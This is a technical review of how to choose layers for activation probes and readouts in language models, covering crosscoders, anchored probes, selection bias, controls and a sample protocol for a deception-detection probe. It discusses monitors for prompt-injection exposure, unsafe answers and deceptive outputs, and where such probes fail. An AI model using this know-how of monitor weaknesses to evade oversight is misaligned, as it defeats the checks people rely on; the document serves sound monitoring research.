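Another option is to concatenate the layers, which means joining their activations into one long vector and training a single probe on it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tried this with three adjacent layers, for probes that detect whether an AI agent has read text containing hidden malicious instructions. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* concatenated every layer, for probes that detect unsafe answers to prompts from two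 datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. The table shows the AUROC for each comparison:

| Task | Multi-layer readout | One layer | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Average of the five best linear probes | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| False answers | Small transformer over all layers | 0.952 | 0.928 |
| Hidden instructions | Linear probe, three layers concatenated | 0.964 | 0.956 |
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | Linear probe, all layers concatenated | 0.965 | 0.961 |
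| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | Linear probe, all layers concatenated | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Unsafe answers, BeaverTails | MLP, all layers concatenated | 0.925 | 0.847 |
| Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat | MLP, all layers concatenated | 0.835 | 0.729 |

"One layer" means the best layer for false answers, the layer 80% of the way through the model for unsafe answers, and an average over four layers for hidden instructions. Concatenation did about as well as a reasonable single layer with linear probes and much worse with MLPs. It may still be a good default for someone who can't test which layer works best, because it clearly beat probes at shallow layers on trivia questions.

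### Crosscoders

A crosscoder applies the idea of reading several layers to sparse autoencoders. It learns one dictionary of features but gives each feature separate weights at every layer:

z = ReLU(W_enc(1)·h(1) + … + W_enc(n)·h(n) + b)

ĥ(l) = W_dec(l)·z + c(l)

Here z holds the features' strengths, ĥ(l) is the reconstruction of layer l, and b and c(l) are constants. Each feature has one strength shared by all layers but a separate direction at each layer.

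A crosscoder can distinguish a feature that rotates between layers from one that disappears. Suppose a feature points along (1, 0) at layer 10 and (0, 1) at layer 20. An autoencoder with one direction per feature, like the one Lawson and colleagues trained on all layers, needs two features to represent it, and each would seem to be active at only one layer. A crosscoder can represent it as a single feature. The lengths of that feature's vectors in W_dec show at which layers it is present, and the angle between them shows how far it has rotated.

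However, a crosscoder can make features look more persistent than they are. Its training penalises many active features, and merging two that usually occur together reduces this penalty. If "Paris" at layer 10 nearly always occurs with "France" at layer 20, the crosscoder may learn one feature for both, even though the model has moved from one concept to another. Texts about Lyon would help reveal this, because they should activate "France" without "Paris".

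Crosscoders can also be very large. A crosscoder with 32,768 features needs about 268 million encoder and decoder weights for each layer that has 4,096 numbers per token. Covering all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would take 8.6 billion weights, more than the model has.

### Distances to reference examples

A relative representation describes an activation by its distances to the activations of fixed examples, called anchors. The distance is the angle between two activations:

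s(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖·‖v‖) )

With 300 anchors, every activation becomes a list of 300 angles, and the angle at each position in the list is measured to the same anchor whichever model or layer the activation came from. The main method in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* concatenates the activations from all layers before computing the angles. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduces 131,072 numbers to 300 for trivia and maths questions, or 600 for safety.

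The paper compares linear probes on these angles, called anchored probes, with ordinary linear probes on the layer 80% of the way through the model. On the same model, the two kinds of probe had AUROCs within 1.4 points of each other on six trivia datasets. The anchored probes were 1.6 and 1.1 points worse on the two safety datasets. They were 3.9 points better at predicting whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct, scoring 81.8 against 77.9. Anchored probes that read only the layer at 80% depth scored 81.6, so the gain on maths came from the anchors and not from reading every layer.

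Reading several layers did help when the model changed after training. Compressing the weights of Qwen2.5-3B to four bits lowered the AUROC of ordinary single-layer probes by 3.6 points on average, mostly because of one layer. Single-layer anchored probes lost 2.6 points, but anchored probes that combined six layers lost only 0.3.

The main experiments test transfer between models, not between layers. Probes trained on one model and used on another kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC, averaged within each type of task. Before each test, the researchers chose which model's probe to transfer by checking how well each probe did on the other models with labels.

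A similar test between layers would train a probe on angles at layer 10 and apply it to angles at layer 25, measured from the anchors' own activations at layer 25. The probe would still work if all activations were rotated together or multiplied by the same positive number, because neither changes the angles. Shifting all the activations does change them. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are 180° apart, but only 37° apart after a shift of (0, 3). Subtracting each layer's average first would fix this. The angles also change if some coordinates grow more than others, or if a concept rotates relative to everything else.

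The results for transfer between models suggest that anchors wouldn't solve every transfer problem between layers either. Probes for correct maths solutions reached an AUROC of only 52.4 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, while new probes trained on that model reached 78.7. The scale of the angles can also matter. MLP probes transferred much better when the researchers standardised the angles using the new model's anchors, with AUROC rising from 57.7 to 76.5 on BeaverTails. In a smaller check with linear probes, standardising changed AUROC by about one point at most. Typical angles may also differ between layers, so standardising them separately at each layer would be sensible.

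### Does reading every layer hide the source of the signal?

A reasonable objection to multi-layer readouts is that they avoid choosing a layer but make it harder to tell where the signal came from. A linear probe on concatenated layers may seem to avoid this problem, because its score is a sum with one term per layer:

score = w(1)·h(1) + … + w(n)·h(n) + b

How a probe that reads several layers divides its weight between them is partly arbitrary. If two neighbouring layers have almost the same activation, the probe could put its whole weight vector w on one of them, or half on each, and the scores would be nearly identical. Splitting w halves the sum of the squared weights, so training with a penalty on large weights favours spreading them out. Large weights on many layers therefore don't show that the model needs all of those layers to represent the property.

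Concatenating all layers before computing angles also gives more weight to layers with longer activations. The cosine between two concatenated vectors is a weighted sum of the cosines at each layer, and a layer's weight is proportional to the product of the two activations' lengths there. If activations are four times as long at the last layer as at the first, the last layer counts 16 times as much. The method doesn't normalise each layer first, so a representation that nominally covers the whole model may mostly reflect its late layers.

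The other part of the objection, that extra parameters make overfitting more likely, fits the MLP results. An MLP with 64 hidden units has about 262,000 weights in its first layer when it reads one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and about 8.4 million when it reads all 32. The researchers had only 600 training examples per safety dataset. They suggest that the larger input may need different regularisation, but they didn't test this for the MLPs.

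Stronger regularisation helped linear probes slightly. On a four-choice version of the TruthfulQA dataset, regularising an all-layer probe 100 times more strongly raised its AUROC from 84.3 to 85.8, just above the 85.5 of a single-layer probe. An all-layer probe can reduce its regularisation penalty by spreading weights over similar layers, so a fair comparison requires choosing the regularisation strength for each kind of probe separately, using validation data.

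The importance of the lost location depends on the readout's purpose. A monitor that only has to raise an alarm can work well without anyone knowing which layer triggered it. A claim about where a model represents something needs more evidence. One test is to retrain the readout without a given layer, although the score may hardly change if neighbouring layers hold the same information. It's therefore better to remove whole blocks of layers and to report the scores of single-layer probes trained on the same examples. For a multi-layer oracle, researchers could replace one layer's activations with those from another prompt and see whether the answer changes.

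## How should the layer be chosen and justified before a readout is trained?

Researchers should choose a layer based on what the readout will be used for, using data separate from the final test set. Once the activations are saved, training a simple probe at every layer often takes less than a minute, so researchers rarely have a good reason to copy a layer number from another paper. But the best of 40 layers usually scores too high on the data used to select it, so its performance has to be measured on new examples.

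### What is the readout for?

Four common purposes need different evidence:

| Purpose | Evidence that justifies a layer |
|---|---|
| Detecting a property | The readout's score there on held-out examples like those it will meet in use |
| Steering | A change in behaviour after an intervention at that layer |
| Locating a computation | Patching effects there and at the layers on either side |
| Auditing without a hypothesis | Recovery of several kinds of known fact from that layer |

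A detector only has to read the property, so a late layer can be a good choice even if the model has already used the information and patching there changes nothing.

Good decoding at a layer doesn't justify steering there. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 because linear probes for all its domains performed close to their best there. Adding a probe's weights to the activations at a single layer had no effect on the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers detected the change at first, but it disappeared within a few layers. Steering at a range of layers carried the change through to the output. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses its probing and steering layers separately, which seems right because probing and steering performance peaked nine layers apart in Gemma-3-27B.

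Good decoding isn't enough to show where a model computes something either, so that purpose also needs patching or a similar causal test.

Choosing a layer is hardest when an audit has no hypothesis, because there is no single score to maximise. In the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, for example, a verbalizer reading from two-thirds of the way through the model did not output the concept, while one reading from an earlier layer did. It's safer to read at least two well-separated layers and to test each with several kinds of planted facts.

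If compute allows for a decoder at only one layer, simple probes for several properties can guide the choice. Suppose three such probes score 0.95, 0.94 and 0.60 at layer 20, and 0.88, 0.87 and 0.85 at layer 30. Layer 20 is better for the first two properties, but layer 30 is better for an audit because a decoder trained there is less likely to miss something entirely.

### How much does the best layer move?

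The best layer depends heavily on which tokens the probe reads. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, trained probes at every layer of 25 models on 13 datasets. Probes that read the average activation over all tokens did best at an early layer in 61.1% of runs, while probes that read the CLS token, which some models use to summarise the whole input, did best at a late layer in 66.8%. These percentages may be quite different for current chatbots, because most of the models tested are encoders, which read text in both directions, and those in the main experiments had at most 581 million parameters.

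*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence in 16 generative models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers probed for properties of a word's spelling, either at the word's tokens or at the last token of a question about the word. They measured how much the probes' accuracy exceeded that of a baseline that uses only simple features of the word, such as its length.

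At the word's own tokens, 73% of the signal for its last letter was in the embedding, before the first layer. At the end of the question, the signal rose briefly about 10% of the way through every model, then rose again past the halfway point, much more strongly in larger models. A layer that suits a small model may therefore be a poor choice for a larger one.

For probes of word length, the choice of token mattered more than the choice of layer. Probes at the word's last token beat the baseline by only 0.003, but probes at the end of the question beat it by 0.383 when the prompt included three worked examples. So researchers should choose the token before comparing layers, or search over both together. The difference between tokens can also be small. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues found that preference probes at three neighbouring tokens at the end of the user's turn had r values within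 0.01 of one another, though averaging over the tokens of the task was visibly worse.

The best layer also varies between properties within one model. In a 42-layer model, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) detected with about 80% accuracy, from layers 10 to 25, whether the model had bypassed its written reasoning. Its MLP probe for whether errors in the reasoning had propagated did best at layer 28, with 86.2%. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) trained linear probes at a range of middle and late layers on several datasets, and no layer was best on all of them.

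Model size also affects which layer works best, but the effect is easy to misread from layer numbers alone. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) reports that task probes peaked around layers 5–6 in distilgpt2, while in gpt2-medium accuracy rose sharply in the second half and approached 90% in the final layers. Since distilgpt2 has only six layers, both peaks are near the end of the model. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* provides stronger evidence, because the peak depth differed across eight models. Some models had a broad plateau of good layers and others only a narrow range.

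When many neighboring layers score about equally well, the exact choice among them hardly matters. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) scored each layer with a partial correlation and found that the scores of a model's top three layers differed by less than 0.015, and by only 0.0006 in Mistral 7B. The main risk is choosing the wrong region of the model, so it's more useful to report the range of layers that work than to justify a single layer.

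### Common reasons for choosing a layer

Many papers choose a layer at a fixed fraction of the model's depth. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, for instance, uses 80% of depth as its standard baseline. Choosing the layer before anyone sees the scores avoids selecting one that scored well by luck. But the results above show that no fraction works everywhere, so a fixed fraction makes more sense as a baseline that the chosen layer has to beat.

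Researchers also often choose a layer because earlier work used it. That's reasonable if the model, property and token all match. The choice may also carry over between versions of one model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the best layer for truthfulness probes was the same in the base and chat versions of every model family tested. But papers number layers differently, so the same number can refer to different layers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* counts from 0, so its "layer 17" is the output of the 18th layer. According to *Stories in Space*, the layer numbers in one figure's titles are off by one.

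For detection, the best option is usually to sweep the layers with probes that are quick to fit. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* scored all 32 layers of a model with mass-mean probes, which need no optimisation because their direction is just the difference between the two classes' average activations. The paper used five-fold cross-validation on the training set, kept matched pairs of examples in the same fold, and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. It also plotted the curve for logistic regression as a check.

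A quick layer sweep can mislead if it uses a different kind of probe from the final readout. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a reasoning model's final multiple-choice answer from an unfinished chain of thought. Linear probes on single tokens were near chance at every layer, so a sweep with them would have suggested that no layer was worth using. But probes that learned which tokens to attend to succeeded in the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three-quarters of GPT-OSS's.

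A simple probe can still find the right layers if its scores are too low by about the same amount at every layer. On a three-way classification task in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, an MLP beat the linear probe by about 7 percentage points across layers, so both would have led to similar choices. To check, one can train the final readout at two or three layers that the simple probe ranks differently. This is practical for an MLP, but much less so for a verbalizer that takes days to train.

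Causal tests are necessary for steering and for locating a computation, but they're a poor way to choose a layer for detection because they can rule out late layers where the property is easiest to read, and they take far more compute than fitting a probe.

### Geometric measures that need no labels

A few methods choose a layer from the shape of its activations alone. Batra and colleagues propose an index that favours layers whose activations spread over many directions. It measures this spread with the effective rank,

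e = exp(−Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the layer's table of activations, divided by the sum of all the singular values. If k directions are equally strong and the rest are negligible, e equals k. The index adds terms for numerical stability, for departures from a simple power law, and for depth. The depth term is d⁴(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the way through the model, so it is largest at 80%.

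On encoders, the layer chosen by the index scored an average of 1.20 points higher than the last layer, while the best layer scored 3.00 points higher. Without the depth term, the gain fell to 0.73, so more than a third of it came from what is effectively a rule for choosing a layer at a fixed fraction of the model's depth. On four small decoder-only models, the gain was 0.11 out of a possible 1.60, which is too little to justify relying on the index for such models.

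*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) selects a layer using the intrinsic dimension of its activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring activations vary. The method estimates this dimension from the ratio of each activation's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In D dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first for a fraction μ^(−D) of points. With μ = 2, that's 25% of points in two dimensions and 0.1% in ten.

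The dimension often peaks twice, once in the middle of the model and again near the end. Wang and colleagues think the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects surface details needed to predict the next token. They therefore choose the layer at the first peak, unless the dimension climbs steadily to a higher value over the next few layers.

They compared this rule with six others, including the validation loss of a probe trained at each layer. The table gives the average AUROC of an MLP hallucination probe at the chosen layer:

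| Task and model | First peak in dimension | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Question answering, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.853 | 0.846 |
| Summarisation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.608 | 0.591 |
| Summarisation, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.771 | 0.712 |

The two are nearly tied on question answering, but the gap is larger on summarisation. One possible reason is that validation loss penalises overconfidence, which doesn't affect AUROC, and selecting layers by validation AUROC might have closed part of the gap. Wang and colleagues also designed their rule after looking at how the dimension changed across layers, so the comparison may slightly favour it.

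Computing the intrinsic dimension for all 32 layers of the Llama model took about 10 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for the validation loss. This difference is trivial, and anyone about to train a probe already has labels. A geometric measure also gives the same layer for every property if the prompts and tokens are the same, even though different properties can peak at different layers. It may be most useful for open-ended decoders, which have no single set of labels, but neither paper tests this.

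The two papers also disagree on which geometric properties matter. Effective rank was the best single measure for the encoders but the worst of the seven rules for question answering with Mistral.

### The best of many layers looks too good

Suppose a model has 40 layers, and a probe at any of them has a true accuracy of 70%. A researcher tests all 40 probes on the same 100 examples and reports the best score. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 0.046. The largest of 40 independent normal errors is on average 2.16 standard errors above zero, so the expected best score is about 0.70 + 2.16 × 0.046 = 0.80, even though the chosen layer is no better than the others.

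Real layers aren't independent, because their probes tend to make mistakes on the same examples. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the expected best score is approximately

p + m·√(p(1 − p)/n)·√(1 − ρ)

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of examples and m is 2.16 for 40 layers. With p = 0.70, this gives:

| Correlation between layers' errors | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
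|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The inflation also shrinks if one layer really is much better than the rest, since luck then has less influence on which one is chosen. It grows if the search covers tokens, probe types and regularisation strengths as well as layers. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites research in which the inflation increased with the number of options and was worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds, which are common in probing datasets.

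Measured inflation in language models has been small. Acharya and colleagues used 12 layers and 800 examples per task, and found that peak accuracy exceeded the accuracy at layers chosen on separate data by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The formula gives 0.026 for independent layers with a true accuracy of 0.70, so these smaller values are about what one would expect from correlated layers.

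*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports negligible bias for probes of correctness, at +0.005 in one model and −0.026 in another. But its description of the test mentions searching only over the number of dimensions the probe uses, not over layers, so the result is weak evidence that choosing the layer on the test data is harmless.

Choosing the layer on test data can inflate scores much more in other settings. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) studied models of brain recordings in 36 combinations of model, benchmark and initialisation. Choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer chosen on test data appeared to beat the model's output, but one chosen on validation data did worse. In one of these, an advantage of 0.006 became a deficit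 of 0.139.

Choosing the best layer separately for each held-out domain inflates transfer scores. This would be a serious flaw in a paper claiming that transfer is good, but it matters less when the claim is that transfer is weak. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) chose layers this way when testing how well probes for questions with missing information transfer between domains, and it labels the results as optimistic upper bounds. It argues that transfer is weak in some domains, and inflated scores can't have produced that conclusion.

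The paper also corrects its significance tests for the number of layers. With up to 49 layers, it requires p < 0.05/49, or about 0.001, and even its weakest main result is well below that threshold. This shows that the probe does better than chance, but the correction doesn't remove any inflation from the score.

### Choosing the layer inside the training data

The simplest solution is to split the examples into three sets: one to train the probes, one to choose the layer, and one to test the probe at that layer. With only a few hundred examples, nested cross-validation makes better use of the data. An outer loop holds out each part of the data in turn for testing, and an inner loop chooses the layer using only the rest. As *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains, the outer loop's score evaluates the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than one probe.

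Tsatsos provides a good example for probes that detect harmful requests. His main dataset, XSTest, has 450 prompts, with safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process and killing a person. He divided them into eight groups so that prompts built around the same words stayed together, then did the following for each group:

1. He set the group aside for testing.
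2. At every layer, he fitted a difference-of-means probe on six of the other seven groups and scored it on the seventh, rotating through all seven.
3. He chose the layer with the best average score.
4. He trained a logistic regression at that layer on all seven groups and tested it on the group he had set aside.

The chosen layer could therefore differ from fold to fold. To check whether this mattered, Tsatsos repeated the analysis with one fixed layer per model, the median of the chosen ones:

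| Base model | Layers chosen in the eight folds | Fixed layer | AUROC, layer chosen per fold | AUROC, fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17–19 in seven, 27 in one | 18 | 0.878 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12–23 | 17 | 0.908 | 0.889 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27–45 | 40 | 0.899 | 0.891 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43 in six, 29 and 47 in the others | 43 | 0.931 | 0.934 |

The two sets of scores differ by at most 0.019, even though the choices for Qwen2.5-14B span 18 layers. This suggests that a broad range of layers performs about equally well, and that small changes to the data determine which one is chosen. The fixed-layer scores aren't fully independent, because each group was used to choose the layer in the folds where it was part of the training data. These scores are therefore a check on stability, not a second unbiased estimate.

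Tsatsos's main result, that base-model probes work about as well on successor models, also holds under the check. With fixed layers, his text gives the change in AUROC for the reasoning models as −0.013 to +0.011, but his table lists −0.019 for the Llama model. This discrepancy is too small to alter the conclusion.

In one fold, the procedure picked the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, layer 27. The software Tsatsos used returns that layer's activations after the model's final normalisation, so they aren't comparable with those from other layers. It's sensible to leave the last layer out of a sweep or treat it separately.

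Nested selection can't make the test data more representative, and it fails if related examples end up on both sides of a split. When Tsatsos applied the fixed-layer probes to prompts from another benchmark, not used for training or layer selection, AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840. Anyone who plans to use a probe on new kinds of input should therefore hold out whole kinds of input rather than random examples.

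Researchers can't always avoid overlap between the data they use to choose a layer and the data they use to test it, but they can report it. Gilg and colleagues picked layer 23 for steering using 50 pairs of tasks and measured the main effect on 150 pairs from the same pool. They disclose that two pairs appeared in both sets and that 38 of the 150 contained at least one task from the first set. They also say they decided which range of steering strengths to display after seeing the results.

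These details let a reader estimate how much the overlap could have affected the result. With the strongest steering shown, the model picked the favoured task about 99% of the time. Even if steering worked every time on the 38 overlapping pairs, it must have worked about 98.7% of the time on the other 112 to produce that average. The overlap therefore can't explain the effect, although excluding the 38 pairs would have been cleaner.

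### Controls for a layer's score

A readout can score well on held-out data because of something other than the property of interest. Four controls test for different versions of this problem.

A **control task**, an idea from Hewitt and Liang (2019), measures how much a probe can learn by memorising. In the original version, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose the real and control accuracies are 97% and 90% at layer 5, and 96% and 70% at layer 15. Layer 15 is the better choice despite its slightly lower accuracy on the real task, because its probe has a selectivity of 26 points, compared with 7 at layer 5.

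The same idea works for measurements other than accuracy. To test whether the direction for unsafe prompts rotates unusually far between a base model and its reasoning successor, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". These control directions rotated by similar amounts, and the one for prompt length rotated more than the unsafe-prompt direction in every model. A study of rotation between layers could use the same control.

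A **text-only classifier** shows whether activations provide information that the text alone does not. Tsatsos's best one used short sequences of characters and had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. On the other benchmark it scored 0.640, only 0.03 below the probe for Llama-3.1-8B. An advantage that small may not justify reading activations.

The text-only score is the same for every layer, so subtracting it doesn't change which layer ranks first. The test set needs examples where the wording predicts the property incorrectly, to separate layers that track the property from layers that track the wording. Gilg and colleagues used an evil persona, which prefers harmful tasks to benign ones. Their probe at layer 32 scored harmful tasks lower than benign ones by 4.52 under the default assistant, but higher by 1.15 under the evil persona. A probe trained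 on a separate text-embedding model still scored harmful tasks lower. Running this test at every layer would show where the preference signal stops following the text alone.

An **untrained model** with the same architecture and random weights shows how much of a layer's score comes from the architecture. Even random layers preserve information about the words in the prompt, so a probe for a property that depends on one word might work well in an untrained model. In the EEG study, an intermediate layer chosen on validation data still did better in 11 of the 36 combinations. The largest advantage was 0.202, but the untrained model's curve followed the trained one's, so training couldn't have produced that peak.

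A **shuffled baseline** repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of layer, after randomly reassigning the labels among examples. If researchers pick the best of 40 independent layers using 100 test examples with two equally common classes, shuffled labels give an expected best accuracy of about 61% rather than 50%. If they choose the layer using only the training data, the average test accuracy over many shuffles should be 50%. A higher average suggests that information is leaking between the splits, for example through near-duplicate prompts. Acharya and colleagues used word-only baselines and kept each word on one side of the split, but they acknowledge running no random-label control.

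### A protocol for a deception probe

Researchers can avoid most of these problems more easily if they write down their choices before training. The table gives a protocol for a hypothetical linear probe that detects deceptive answers from a 60-layer model. The researchers have 12 kinds of scenario, each with 100 honest and 100 deceptive answers.

| Decision | Plan for the deception probe |
|---|---|
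| Purpose | Flag deceptive answers for human review; make no claim about steering or where deception arises |
| Candidate layers | Every third layer from 18 to 54, so 13 in total, reading the average over the answer's tokens |
| Selection data | Nine kinds of scenario, leaving out one at a time; the other three are only for the final test |
| Metric | AUROC for choosing the layer and for the main result, plus the share of deceptive answers caught when 5% of honest ones trigger an alarm |
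| Selection rule | Highest average AUROC; if several layers are within 0.01 of the best, the one nearest their middle |
| Controls | A text-only classifier, which the probe must beat by 0.05; shuffled labels; an unrelated label, such as whether the answer is longer than the median; an untrained copy of the model |
| Neighbouring layers | New probes three layers before and after the chosen one; a drop of more than 0.05 at either counts as a warning |
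| If the chosen layer fails | Report its score as the main result, show all other layers as exploratory, and don't switch layers without new test scenarios |

The candidate layers start at 18 because probes in the first 30% of a model may detect differences in the prompt rather than deception. They stop at 54 because the final layers mostly encode the next token. The selection rule favours the middle of a plateau, where a small error in the choice makes little difference.

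Suppose probes at layers 30, 33 and 36 score 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92 on the selection data, and no other layer exceeds 0.90. The rule picks layer 33. On the three test scenarios, its probe scores 0.84 and the text-only classifier scores 0.82, so the probe misses the required margin. The researchers then look at the other layers and see that layer 45 scores 0.89 on the same test data.

Layer 45's advantage in detecting deception could easily be luck, because it is the best of 13 layers on data from only three kinds of scenario. The advantage may well be real, for instance if probes at the middle layers learned details of the nine training scenarios. Under the protocol, the researchers report that the probe at layer 33 failed, publish the scores for every layer, and test layer 45 on scenarios they haven't used yet before presenting it as the right layer.
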